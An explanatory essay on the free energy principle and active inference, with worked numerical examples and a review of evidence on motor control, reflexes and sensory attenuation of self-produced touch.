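# Perception and action as two ways of minimising free energy

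## What is free energy, and why would a brain reduce it?

The free energy principle is a theory about what living things, and brains in particular, must do to stay in existence. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, developed it with colleagues from the mid-2000s onwards. On this theory, an organism embodies a model of how the world produces its sensations, and it keeps its sensations close to what the model predicts. It can do so by changing its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing its sensations, which is action. For example, someone who expects a warm room and feels a draught can conclude that the room is cold, or can get up and shut the window. On Friston's account, perception and action both reduce a single quantity, variational free energy.

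### Perception as inference

The idea that seeing is a kind of guessing goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist. The light that reaches an eye is not enough to determine what is out there, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. Helmholtz held that the brain resolves this ambiguity by unconscious inference from what it already knows. *Prediction, perception and agency* traces the idea from Helmholtz to the psychologist Richard Gregory, who later compared a percept to a scientific hypothesis. Helmholtz also described each movement that alters how objects look as "an experiment" that tests whether we have understood them, in a passage that heads one section of *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*.

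Helmholtz also gave thermodynamics its concept of free energy, a measure of how much work a system can do. Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* that he never connected it with perception. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel made the connection in the 1990s with a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. One pathway ran upwards from the input to its hidden causes, and another ran downwards from causes to simulated input. Learning reduced a quantity with the same mathematical form as Helmholtz's free energy. The two share only that form, and nothing that follows concerns heat or fuel.

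The other source of the idea is predictive coding, an old signal-processing technique that works with the differences between a signal and a prediction of it. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard used it to model the visual cortex. Some nodes in their network encoded the difference between the input and the network's prediction. When trained on natural images, the network learned features resembling those that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) explains that Friston's version also learned how noisy each source of information was, and so how much weight to give it, and that Friston recognised the whole procedure as a way of minimising free energy.

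Between 2006 and 2010, Friston extended his claims from the cortex to behaviour, and then to living things in general. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) solved a benchmark control problem with a simulated agent, without using any notion of reward.

### The model and its surprises

Write s for the hidden state of the world and o for the observation, that is, the sensation. A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o,s), which assigns a probability to every combination of the two. It has two parts. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each state before any evidence comes in. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of the observation if the state were s. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each state once the observation is in:

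p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

Bogacz imagines a simple animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The light's intensity equals the square of the food's size. The animal expects a size of 3, with a variance of 1, and its receptor registers an intensity of 2, with a variance of 1. From the reading alone, the size would be about 1.4, the square root of 2. Given both the reading and the expectation, the most probable size is about 1.6. This is much closer to 1.4 than to 3 because food of size 3 should have reflected an intensity of 9.

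The denominator of Bayes' rule, p(o), is the probability of the observation under the model as a whole. Its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), is called the surprise. It is zero for an observation that was certain and rises as the observation becomes less probable. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) complain in *The free energy principle for action and perception* that the word has caused much confusion, because it does not refer to the feeling of surprise.

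Friston and colleagues argue that an animal must keep its long-run average surprise low to survive. It can live only within a narrow range of conditions, so it must keep returning to a small set of states over its lifetime. A fish out of water, for example, is in an improbable state for a fish and cannot stay in it for long. The argument works only if the improbable states are the harmful ones. Buckley and colleagues identify this as an implicit assumption, which evolution may have made true.

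An organism usually can't compute p(o), because it would have to add up p(o,s) over every state the world could be in. With only thirty yes-or-no features, the sum already has more than a billion terms. For continuous features such as size, the sum becomes an integral, which often can only be evaluated with numerical methods that require a lot of computation.

### Free energy

The way round this is to start from a guess. Let q(s) be the organism's current belief, a probability for each state, which need not be the right one. Variational free energy is

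F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

where E_q means the average over states, weighted by q. Both ingredients are to hand. The belief q is the organism's own, and for any particular state the model yields p(o,s) by multiplying the prior and the likelihood. The troublesome p(o) appears nowhere.

To see what F has to do with surprise takes one more tool. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

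D_KL[q || p] = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s)]

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Now p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), which is just Bayes' rule rearranged. Put that into the definition of F and the logarithm splits in two:

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Free energy, F, is the surprise plus the divergence of the belief from the true posterior. Since the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. The belief has no effect on the surprise, so changing the belief can lower F only by bringing the belief closer to the posterior. An organism that lowers F this way is doing approximate Bayesian inference without computing p(o).

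But p(o,s) also equals p(o|s) times p(s), and splitting it along that line gives another useful form:

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The divergence is the complexity of the belief, or how far it has moved from the prior. The average subtracted from the divergence is the accuracy, or how well the belief accounts for the observation. A belief with low F explains the observation with as little revision as possible. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) compare this to Occam's razor in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. Machine learning researchers maximise the negative of F, which they call the evidence lower bound.

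This is a decent but incomplete reason for a brain to use F. The organism has access only to the total value of F. As Da Costa and colleagues note, F equals the surprise only when the belief matches the posterior exactly, and the difference between them is otherwise generally unknowable. A high F can therefore result from a strange sensation or a bad guess.

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, observes that with a vast number of hypotheses, the average inside F itself takes too long to compute. Practical schemes therefore restrict q to simple shapes, for instance by treating each feature of the world as independent of the others. The best belief of a restricted shape usually differs from the true posterior, and its errors are systematic. Some of these errors also appear in human behaviour, which gives the theory mild support.

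Gottwald and Braun remark that one could design many other error measures with the same minimum as free energy. Statisticians also have sampling methods that approximate the posterior without using free energy. Free energy is a plausible thing for a brain to reduce, but whether brains do so is an open question.

### A worked example

An animal looks at a fruit that is either ripe or unripe, with equal prior probability. Ripe fruit looks red with probability 0.8 and unripe fruit with probability 0.2. This fruit looks red. The probability of that observation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. (In a problem this small the animal could compute the surprise directly, which makes it easy to check the answer.)

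Suppose that the animal has not yet revised its belief, so that q is still 0.5 for ripe and 0.5 for unripe. The joint probabilities p(o,s) are 0.4 and 0.1, and therefore

F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916

Bayes' rule puts the posterior at 0.8 for ripe and 0.2 for unripe. If the animal adopts that belief,

F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693

The table splits both results into their parts, and adds an animal that jumps to the conclusion that the fruit is certainly ripe.

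| Belief (ripe / unripe) | Divergence from posterior | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.223 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

Certainty accounts for the redness better than either of the other beliefs, but it also has higher complexity, so the animal's free energy is exactly as high as if it had learned nothing.

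Perception cannot reduce F below 0.693, because no belief about this fruit can change the surprise of the sensation itself. Over a longer period, the animal could lower F by learning a different model, in which red fruit is more common. With the model fixed, it has to act to get a different sensation and reduce F further.

A new sensation reduces the animal's surprise only if the model gives it a higher probability than the current one. In this example, red and non-red appearances both have a probability of 0.5, so the animal gains nothing by looking for a fruit of a different colour. If the prior for ripe fruit is raised to 0.9, a red appearance has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.301, while a non-red appearance has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.347. An animal with this model that sees a green fruit can reduce its surprise considerably by moving on until it sees a red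 one. It behaves as if it wanted ripe fruit, although its model contains only probabilities.

Philosophers call the difference between the two remedies direction of fit. Beliefs are like maps, which a cartographer corrects if they don't match the town, while desires are like an architect's plans, which the builders must follow even if that means rebuilding. A mismatch with the world is therefore a reason to change a belief, but when the mismatch is with a desire, it is a reason to change the world. F measures how large the mismatch is, and its definition doesn't specify which side should change.

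### Three separate claims

The Bayesian brain hypothesis, the free energy principle and active inference are three claims that differ a good deal in scope but are easy to confuse.

The Bayesian brain hypothesis holds that brains turn priors into posteriors according to Bayes' rule, or something close to it. As Gershman describes it, the hypothesis concerns the consistency of beliefs and doesn't specify which priors people have. The brain need only work as if it had a generative model, which may not exist explicitly in the brain. The hypothesis has considerable support but also many known exceptions.

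For a passive observer with no restriction on q, minimising F is Bayesian inference, so a perception experiment that supports the Bayesian brain does not by itself support free energy. Predictive coding is a narrower theory, which Friston and colleagues derived from F only by adding assumptions: a hierarchical model, beliefs in the form of independent bell curves, a quadratic approximation to F, and a procedure that follows the slope of F downhill.

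The free energy principle applies to any system that keeps itself in existence, including bacteria as well as brains. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) state its question as "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself explain how to throw a ball. They say the principle cannot be falsified because it is mathematical, but a specific generative model of a particular creature can be.

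The free energy principle may not require inference in Helmholtz's sense. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that the two are conceptually independent, because we can explain how the principle applies to an organism by how the organism is coupled to its surroundings.

Active inference is a theory of behaviour in which an agent acts by fulfilling predictions about its own sensations. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) describes a version in which actions ultimately reduce to reflexes, as muscles contract and glands secrete to bring about the bodily sensations that the agent predicts. For an agent that models its world as discrete states changing in discrete steps, Kenny derives active inference from standard approximation methods, without relying on the wider free energy principle.

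Someone can therefore accept active inference but doubt the free energy principle. They can also accept that the brain perceives by Bayesian inference but think it acts to gain reward, which is the traditional view of action that Friston and colleagues set out to replace in 2009.

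## How do changing a belief and moving the body each lower free energy?

The equations for perception and action are short if every probability distribution in the generative model is a bell curve. Buckley and colleagues derive them for this case, which was the most common version of the theory when they wrote.

### Free energy as prediction error

Suppose that an agent expects the hidden state s to be close to some value m₀, with variance v_s. It also expects the observation o to be close to g(s), with variance v_o, where the function g gives the sensation that each state should produce. (In Bogacz's example of the animal and its food, g squares the size of the food to give the intensity of the light.) The agent's belief q is a narrow bell curve centred on m, its best estimate of the state. Leaving out terms that depend only on the variances, free energy is then approximately

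F = (o − g(m))² / 2v_o + (m − m₀)² / 2v_s

The sensory prediction error, o − g(m), is the difference between the actual sensation and the one the belief predicts. The other error, m − m₀, is the difference between the belief and the prior expectation. The two terms are the forms that inaccuracy and complexity take when the distributions are bell curves. Dividing by a variance is the same as multiplying by a precision, so a small error in a signal the agent takes to be precise can raise F as much as a large error in a noisy one.

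Buckley and colleagues point out that, under this simplification, the brain represents only the most likely state of the world and not the rest of the distribution. The drawback is that one narrow bell curve can't represent the belief of someone who hears a noise downstairs and thinks it is either the cat or a burglar.

### The two gradients

An agent can reduce F by gradient descent, which means working out which way F slopes and taking small steps downhill. For the belief, the slope is the derivative of F with respect to m. In the simplest case, where the sensation directly reports the state and g(m) = m, the belief changes at the rate

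dm/dt = k [ (o − m)/v_o − (m − m₀)/v_s ]

where k sets the speed. The sensation draws the belief towards o and the prior draws it towards m₀. The belief stops changing when the two balance.

The action, a, does not appear in F at all. It can affect F only through the sensation, so its slope has to be calculated in two stages: how the sensation changes with the action, and how F changes with the sensation. This gives

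da/dt = −k_a (do/da) (o − m)/v_o

Both equations follow the slope of the same F, which is why *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) describes F as a common objective function for action and perception. But the prior does not appear in the action equation, because its term in F does not contain o, so action can only bring the sensation into line with what the agent currently believes.

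The action equation also contains the factor do/da, which the belief equation lacks. This factor is the change in sensation that a small change in action produces, and the definition of F does not supply it. If an agent had the wrong sign for do/da, every correction would make the error larger, as when someone turns a shower tap the wrong way.

### A cold animal

An animal expects its body temperature to be 37°C, and its receptors register 35°C. Both variances are 1, so

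F = (35 − m)²/2 + (m − 37)²/2

If the animal first believes its temperature is 37, F is 2, and all of it comes from the sensory error. Perception lowers the belief to 36, where the two errors balance and F is 1.

No other belief gives a lower F. The remaining 1 is the surprise of the reading, leaving out a constant. Under the full model, temperature readings follow a bell curve centred on 37 with a variance of 2 (the sum of the two variances), and (35 − 37)²/(2 × 2) = 1. The only way to reduce F further is to change the temperature.

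Suppose the animal can warm itself by shivering. The sensory error is 35 − 36 = −1 and do/da is positive, so shivering increases under the action equation. If the belief stayed at 36, the warming would stop when the reading reached 36, since there would be no sensory error left, and F would stay at 0.5. But the belief also rises as the reading rises. With equal variances it always settles halfway between the reading and 37, which leaves a new error for action to remove. The process ends only when the reading and the belief both reach the prior of 37.

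| Stage | Reading | Belief | Sensory term | Prior term | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either changes | 35 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Perception has settled | 35 | 36 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Halfway through warming | 36 | 36.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Warming complete | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prior therefore guides the body only through the belief. If the belief followed the reading exactly, the animal would know that it was at 35 and do nothing about it, so whether it acts depends on the balance of precisions.

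Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that had to move to change its temperature. It lived on a line with a heat source at one point, started at a temperature of 20 and was meant to reach 4. Its model included the false assumption that its temperature would drift to 4 on its own. In fact, its temperature depended only on its position. For the first 25 units of time they kept the agent still, and its belief about its temperature settled between 4 and 20. Once they let it move, it travelled away from the heat until its temperature reached 4, at which point its belief was true.

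The agent chose its own velocity, so do/da depended on how steeply the temperature changed along the line at its current position. Buckley and colleagues gave the agent this information, assuming it was hard-wired. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a real animal has hundreds of muscles, and the effect of each one on what the animal sees or hears depends on its posture, where it is looking and what it is holding. It is hard to see how evolution could hard-wire all these effects.

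### Letting the reflexes do it

Proprioception, the sense of the body's position and motion, has a much simpler relation to movement than other senses do. Much of it comes from muscle spindles, which are stretch receptors inside the muscles. Spindles fire more when a muscle lengthens and less when it shortens, so to reduce a spindle's firing, the nervous system only has to contract the muscle that contains it. This means that do/da, the change in sensation with action, always has the same sign, and the wiring of the spinal cord can encode it.

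Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, argue that the brain moves the body by predicting the muscle sensations a movement would produce, and that reflexes in the spinal cord make the prediction come true. They illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex. A tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle. The muscle's spindles fire and excite its motor neurons, and the muscle contracts until the spindles return to their original state.

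A voluntary movement would use the same circuit, but it would start with a change in the prediction, not in the muscle. The motor cortex sends a prediction that the muscle will be shorter than it is. The spindles signal more stretch than predicted, and the mismatch makes the motor neurons fire. In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) describe the comparison as a subtraction at the nerve cell's membrane, where excitatory and inhibitory inputs cancel out if the prediction and the signal match. When the muscle reaches the predicted length, the net force is zero and the movement stops by itself.

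Muscle signals also travel up to the brain, where they update the belief about where the limb is. Adams and colleagues therefore place the same prediction error in two locations. In the spinal cord, movement removes the error, as in the action equation. In the brain, a change of belief removes it, as in the belief equation. (To set a still limb moving, the brain must also give less weight to the evidence that it is still, which *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* discusses as sensory attenuation.)

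The other senses have no such direct route. A person who reaches for a cup predicts how the movement will look, how the cup will feel, and what sensations will come from the muscles. On this account, only the muscle predictions engage the reflexes, and the visual and tactile errors disappear as a by-product when the hand reaches the cup.

### Predictions or commands?

The standard account of movement has more parts. An inverse model starts from the desired outcome and computes motor commands, the signals that set how hard each muscle contracts. A forward model receives a copy of these commands, the efference copy, and predicts the sensations the movement should cause. These predictions help the brain keep track of the limb, because feedback from the body arrives too late to guide a fast movement. In optimal control theory, which Adams and colleagues describe as the dominant version, the inverse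 model picks the commands that minimise some cost attached to the movement.

Adams and colleagues keep only the forward model. A single generative model predicts how a movement will feel and look. Its predictions about the muscles go to the spinal cord, and the predictions that go to the brain's sensory areas replace the efference copy. The agent's prior beliefs about the path its limb will take, rather than a cost function, determine which movement it makes.

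The disagreement is about whether the signals from the motor cortex to the spinal cord are commands, which specify the cause of a movement, or predictions, which specify its consequences. For example, moving a hand to the same position from the lap and from a high shelf takes different muscle contractions, but the muscle lengths at the end are the same.

*Embodied skillful performance* objects that switching to proprioceptive predictions "only apparently solves" the worst problem with inverse models. An arm can reach a given point along countless paths, with many combinations of muscle activity. One path and one combination must still be chosen before the brain can predict how the muscles will feel.

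Adams and colleagues illustrate their answer with a simulation of handwriting. The simulated agent believed that an invisible moving target was pulling its finger along. From that belief, it could predict how its joints would move and what its arm would feel. Predicting effects from causes in this way is easier than working backwards from effects to causes. Without a general proof, I think the simulation shows only that this method can work for one arm and one task.

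The agent used the same machinery to recognise handwriting when it watched someone else write, so one model served for both doing and seeing.

The idea that the brain specifies outcomes and leaves the muscles to reflexes is older than active inference. In the 1950s, the servo hypothesis held that the brain sets a desired muscle length by adjusting the spindles, and the stretch reflex then brings the muscle to that length. The hypothesis failed because the nerves to the spindles and to the main muscle fibres fire together rather than in sequence, and because the reflex is too weak to produce the force needed. Adams and colleagues avoid both problems by proposing that descending signals act directly on the motor neurons and also strengthen the reflex.

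The equilibrium point hypothesis is closer to active inference. It holds that the brain sets the threshold length at which a muscle begins to contract. The threshold is not a prediction of the limb's final position, which also depends on the load. Parr and colleagues show that the equations of active inference become those of the equilibrium point hypothesis under certain assumptions, such as that force grows in proportion to the stretch beyond the threshold. Observing ordinary movements may therefore be of little help in deciding which of the two is right.

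### Evidence from anatomy

Adams and colleagues looked in the brain's wiring for evidence of whether the motor cortex sends predictions or commands. In the visual system, connections that ascend from areas nearer the eye tend to drive the cells they reach. Descending connections spread more widely and mostly modulate how cells respond to other input. In predictive coding, the ascending connections carry errors and the descending ones carry predictions. If the motor cortex sends predictions, its descending connections should resemble those in the visual system. If it sends commands, they should drive the cells they reach.

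Most of the evidence that they collected fits predictions:

- **Spread.** A single nerve fibre from the motor cortex can reach the motor neurons of several muscles. Signals coming up are more focused: of 152 cells in the motor cortex of macaques that responded when an experimenter moved the forelimb, 110 responded to only one joint.
- **Driving power.** Ghosh and Porter stimulated two areas that project to the motor cortex of monkeys. The higher sensory area evoked responses in 90 per cent of the cells they recorded, and the premotor area, which lies above the motor cortex in the proposed hierarchy, in only 30 per cent, although it sends more fibres.
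- **Receptors.** Shima and Tanji found that the descending input to the motor cortex relies much more than the ascending input on NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on what else the cell is receiving.
- **Missing layer.** In sensory areas, ascending signals arrive mainly in the fourth of the cortex's six layers. The motor cortex has very little of this layer, as one might expect if the spinal cord resolves most of the errors before they get there.

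One test contradicted the prediction. Descending connections in vision start mainly in the deep layers of the cortex, but those between motor areas start mainly in the upper layers, as ascending connections do. Adams and colleagues reply that a smaller share of descending than ascending connections still starts in the upper layers. They also concede that their evidence on where motor connections end comes from "an uncomfortably small number of reports".

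This is respectable support, but I would not

 call it decisive. The test assumes that a command must have the same effect in every context. An optimal controller that constantly adjusts its output to feedback could also make use of modulatory connections, so the anatomy counts more against older, one-way models of motor control.

### Evidence from stimulation and injury

Raptis and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of people who held their wrist either bent or straight. The same pulse produced different patterns of muscle activity in the two positions. Adams and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the motor cortex sends commands, since the same command should have the same effect. They acknowledge that feedback from the wrist may instead have changed the cortex's output in response to the pulse.

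Some cells in the motor cortex connect directly to motor neurons, especially those of the hand, and look very much as if they carry commands. Adams and colleagues suggest that most of these cells instead adjust the strength of reflexes. They point out that the cells have their greatest effect in the small muscles of the hand, where the stretch reflex is weakest. The suggestion is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Cortical activity that rises and falls with muscle activity would normally be evidence for commands, but Adams and colleagues can now attribute it to changes in reflex strength.

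Damage to the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord often leaves patients with exaggerated reflexes. Parr and colleagues infer that the pathway normally weakens reflexes by lowering the precision of the prediction error. Equilibrium point theorists explain the stiffness that follows a stroke by a lower threshold, which makes muscles start contracting at shorter lengths. It should be possible to tell these explanations apart, because a change in precision alters how steeply the response grows with stretch, while a change in threshold alters the muscle length at which it begins.

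Parr and colleagues also respond to the old worry that feedback is too slow for reflexes to control movement. In their models, the brain represents velocity and acceleration as well as position, and uses them to extrapolate the current position from delayed signals. If a hand was at 10 cm and moving at 50 cm per second when it sent its signal, 40 milliseconds later it should be at about 12 cm. This works for smooth movements over short delays, but it can't predict a sudden knock.

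### Tests that could separate the accounts

Adams and colleagues predict that the same cells should not send branches both to the spinal cord and to the sensorimotor cortex or the ventrolateral thalamus, which relays movement signals. Their reason is that signals to the spinal cord must concern the near future, because they take time to arrive, while signals that explain incoming sensations must concern the recent past. An efference copy could travel along such a branch. In 2012, Adams and colleagues found no evidence against their prediction.

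Another test would have an animal make the same movement against different loads. The predicted muscle lengths would stay roughly the same, but the commands would have to change. The result would count as evidence only if proponents of active inference specified in advance which cells carry predictions and which adjust the reflexes.

Recent experiments have not decided between active inference and optimal feedback control. Mortensen and Christensen (2026), in *Proprioceptive integration in motor control*, vibrated people's muscles while they reached for targets in virtual reality. Vibration makes the muscle spindles fire more, as if the muscle were stretching faster. This biased people's sense of how fast their arm was moving. The experiment examined whether the brain uses sensed velocity to work out position. Both theories predict that it does, so the experiment can't distinguish between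 them. Most research on active inference has concerned hand movements and vision, according to *Active inference and speech motor control*, which examines speech.

People who have lost proprioception may provide a harder test, because the proposed reflexes depend on that sense. *Cortical candidates for self-other distinction based on visual and action cues* reports that these patients can still adapt their movements to distorted visual feedback, perhaps without noticing. It also suggests blocking the nerves of healthy volunteers to find out whether the brain still responds to a mismatch between a movement and its appearance without muscle signals to compare.

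Parr and colleagues discuss patients with inflamed proprioceptive nerve cells, whose outstretched limbs begin to wander when they close their eyes. They argue that vision normally makes up for the missing muscle signals, and that without it the predictions reach the muscles unchecked. This fits the symptoms, but it also makes the two accounts more alike. If no signal comes back from the muscle, nothing is subtracted from the prediction, which then drives the muscle just as a command would.

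## What decides whether the belief gives way or the body moves?

The cold animal used both routes. Its belief fell from 37 to 36, and then its body warmed up. Many movements could not begin if the belief changed first in this way. When someone lying in bed predicts the feeling of standing up, their muscles and skin provide plenty of evidence that they are still lying down. The quickest way to remove the error is to drop the prediction and stay in bed. For them to get up, something other than free energy itself must make the error drive the muscles instead of changing the prediction.

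### Weighing predictions against the senses

Most proponents of active inference say the outcome depends on precision, the inverse of variance. *Metacognitive Feelings* gives driving as an example. Drivers should trust what they see on a clear road by day, but on a foggy night they should rely more on their memory of how the road curves.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe how the same weighting is meant to produce action. When the brain gives a very high precision to a prediction such as "I am holding the cup", evidence that the hand is empty hardly changes it, so the hand has to move to remove the error.

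The temperature example shows how much of this follows from the equations. The animal expects 37°C and its receptors register 35°C. Suppose that the prior is nine times as precise as the sensor, with v_s = 1/9 and v_o = 1. The belief settles at the average of the two values, weighted by their precisions:

m = (9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 10 = 36.8

If the sensor is nine times as precise as the prior, the belief settles at 35.2. One animal is nearly convinced that it is warm and the other knows that it is cold. It would be natural to expect the convinced animal to shiver harder, because its belief is further from the reading. But the action equation divides the sensory error by the sensor's variance, and this exactly makes up the difference:

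| Precision | Belief | Sensory error | Variance of sensor | Pull on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (both variances 1) | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior nine times as precise | 36.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Sensor nine times as precise | 35.2 | 0.2 | 1/9 | 1.8 |

In general, once the belief has settled,

pull on action = (m₀ − o) / (v_o + v_s)

The two variances add, so swapping them doesn't change the pull. The pull vanishes only if one of them is infinite, for instance when the animal has no expectation about its temperature. In this model, precision therefore determines what the animal believes while it is cold and how hard it shivers, but all three animals end up at 37.

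### Why the expected value must stay fixed

They end up there only if the expected value stays at 37. Animals learn, and F also falls if the expected value moves towards the belief. An animal that stayed at 35 for long enough could come to expect 35. Its prediction errors would then be zero, and it would have no reason to shiver.

Precision doesn't prevent this. A belief settles where the two weighted errors balance, so the pull on the expected value is as strong as the pull on the body, at 1.8 in both of the unequal cases. Where the body and the expected value meet depends on how fast each responds relative to the other. If they respond equally fast, they meet at 36. If the body responds nine times as fast, they meet at 36.8. They meet at 37 only if the animal doesn't relearn the expected value at all.

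This is why the theory needs fixed priors, which are predictions that evidence does not revise, so that only action can remove the error. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) uses the term "first priors" for predictions that take priority over others in the brain's hierarchy. A fixed prior can be imprecise. The variance v_s expresses how closely the animal expects its temperature to stay to 37, not how sure it is that 37 is the right number. A model with more levels would give the animal's confidence in 37 a separate precision, and if that precision were almost unlimited, the 37 would stay in place for life.

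Evolution can fix the prediction of body temperature in advance because the right value hardly changes. It cannot have fixed the prediction that a hand is on a cup, which must persist for about a second despite evidence that the hand is elsewhere and then be replaced by the next prediction.

### Discounting the evidence of being still

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, propose that sensory attenuation occurs because the brain lowers the precision of the senses during movement to protect such short-lived predictions.

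Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that could press on things. It sensed its own force through both muscle sense and touch, and outside forces through touch alone. They gave it the prior belief that it was about to press, and made the precision of its senses fall as the force it expected to produce rose. One parameter controlled how steeply the precision fell. At a setting of 6, the agent pressed as predicted. At 2, the evidence that it was not pressing kept the force it expected to produce low. They describe this as a failure of movement, although when they tried a range of values, a setting of 2 gave about half the full force.

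They connect this result with athletes who "choke" under pressure. Paying close attention to a well-practised movement would raise the precision of the sensations it causes, and so interfere with the prediction that drives it.

The simulation seems to conflict with the temperature example, in which a precise sensor did not stop the animal from warming up. In that example, the sensor's precision made the error smaller by holding the belief close to the reading, but it also gave the error more weight in the action equation, and the two effects cancelled out. One way to make attenuation useful is to separate these effects. The reflex account allows this because it places the same error in both the spinal cord and the brain. If the spinal cord always gave its copy of the error a weight of 1, the pull on action would be 1.8 for the animal that discounts its senses and 0.2 for the animal that trusts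 them.

In the anatomy that Brown and colleagues sketch, the signals that lower precision act on error cells in the thalamus, while the predictions go down to motor neurons in the spinal cord. However, their action equation uses the same weighted error as their belief equation. Timing may also matter, since their agent intended to press only briefly. The idea that a brain can turn down the evidence without also turning down the reflex is an extra assumption about the nervous system that does not follow from minimising free energy alone.

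### Pressing on one's own finger

If the brain discounts its senses during movement, people should feel the results of their own actions less clearly. Brown and colleagues use this to explain why a touch feels weaker and tickles less when people produce it themselves.

The usual way to measure the effect comes from Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*. They had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger, and told each person to return exactly the force they had just felt. Neither person knew the other's instructions. A motor began the exchange with a push of 0.25 newtons, and the force rose by an average of 38 per cent on each turn.

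To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested twelve more people individually. A motor pressed on the left index finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force. When participants pressed on the left finger with the right one, through a force sensor, they consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it directly.

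More recent estimates are a little lower. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, compared direct pressing with using a slider, because errors in remembering the original force should affect both equally. Among about 120 people, direct pressing made a force feel 38 per cent weaker. The reduction was proportional to the force, not a fixed amount, which suggests that the brain predicts how strong the force will be as well as when it will come.

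A simpler explanation would be that the effort of pressing dulls sensation in general. Valè and colleagues tested this with data from an experiment in which the apparatus passed on half, all or double the force of the right finger. People had to press much harder in some conditions than in others to produce the same force on the left finger, but the attenuation stayed between 15 and 17 per cent.

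### Does the brain weaken predicted touch or enhance it?

Some researchers argue instead that the brain enhances the sensations it expects. They reported that a touch on one hand feels stronger when people trigger it with the other hand, provided that the moving hand doesn't touch anything. On their account, force-matching results come from touching something with both hands at once, not from prediction.

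Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, tested how movement affects the perceived strength of touch in three preregistered experiments with 30 people each. Participants felt two taps on the left index finger and said which was stronger. In the first experiment, they triggered some taps by touching a sensor just above the left finger with the right one. These taps felt weaker than the same taps delivered while both hands rested. When participants triggered the tap by moving the right finger through the air, it felt neither weaker nor stronger than at rest.

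The second experiment explained the earlier reports of enhancement. Those studies had compared moving with a condition in which people prepared to move and then received a signal to stop. Job and Kilteni found that stopping a planned movement weakens touch, so an ordinary touch seems strong by comparison.

In the third experiment, participants hit the sensor on 80 per cent of trials. On the rest, the apparatus withdrew the sensor without warning, so the finger touched nothing. The tap on the left finger still felt weaker than normal, although the effect was about 35 per cent smaller than with contact. Simultaneous touch on both hands therefore can't be the whole explanation, and what people expect to feel matters. The effect was modest, roughly 0.2 newtons for a 2-newton tap.

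There is also evidence that the brain predicts a touch before it arrives. Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, recorded the magnetic fields of 24 people's brains. Participants either touched their own left finger through a device, made the same movement 25 cm to the side, or kept still and received the touch. The early response to touch was weakest when they touched themselves. Just before the touch, the cerebellum also influenced the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, more strongly than when the hands were apart.

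### Weaker or less certain?

This is good evidence that the brain predicts touch and weakens the sensation, but it is harder to establish whether it does so by lowering precision. Shergill and colleagues propose that the brain uses a forward model to predict the sensation, then subtracts part of that prediction from it. In the simulations of Brown and colleagues, the agent's best estimate of the force is about right, but the agent is less sure of it. Brown and colleagues assume that people report the highest level they are 90 per cent confident the force reached, so greater uncertainty lowers the reported force. With this assumption, their simulation closely matched the human results.

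If self-made touch loses precision, people should also be worse at telling self-made touches apart. The evidence for such a loss is mixed. Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni (2022), in *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation*, tested 100 people. Self-touch felt weaker to 80 per cent of them, but on average they distinguished between forces equally well whether they or the apparatus produced the tap. Job and Kilteni did find poorer discrimination for self-touch in two of their three experiments. Valè and colleagues found that people's responses varied more from trial to trial when they pressed directly, but attribute this to noise in the brain's prediction.

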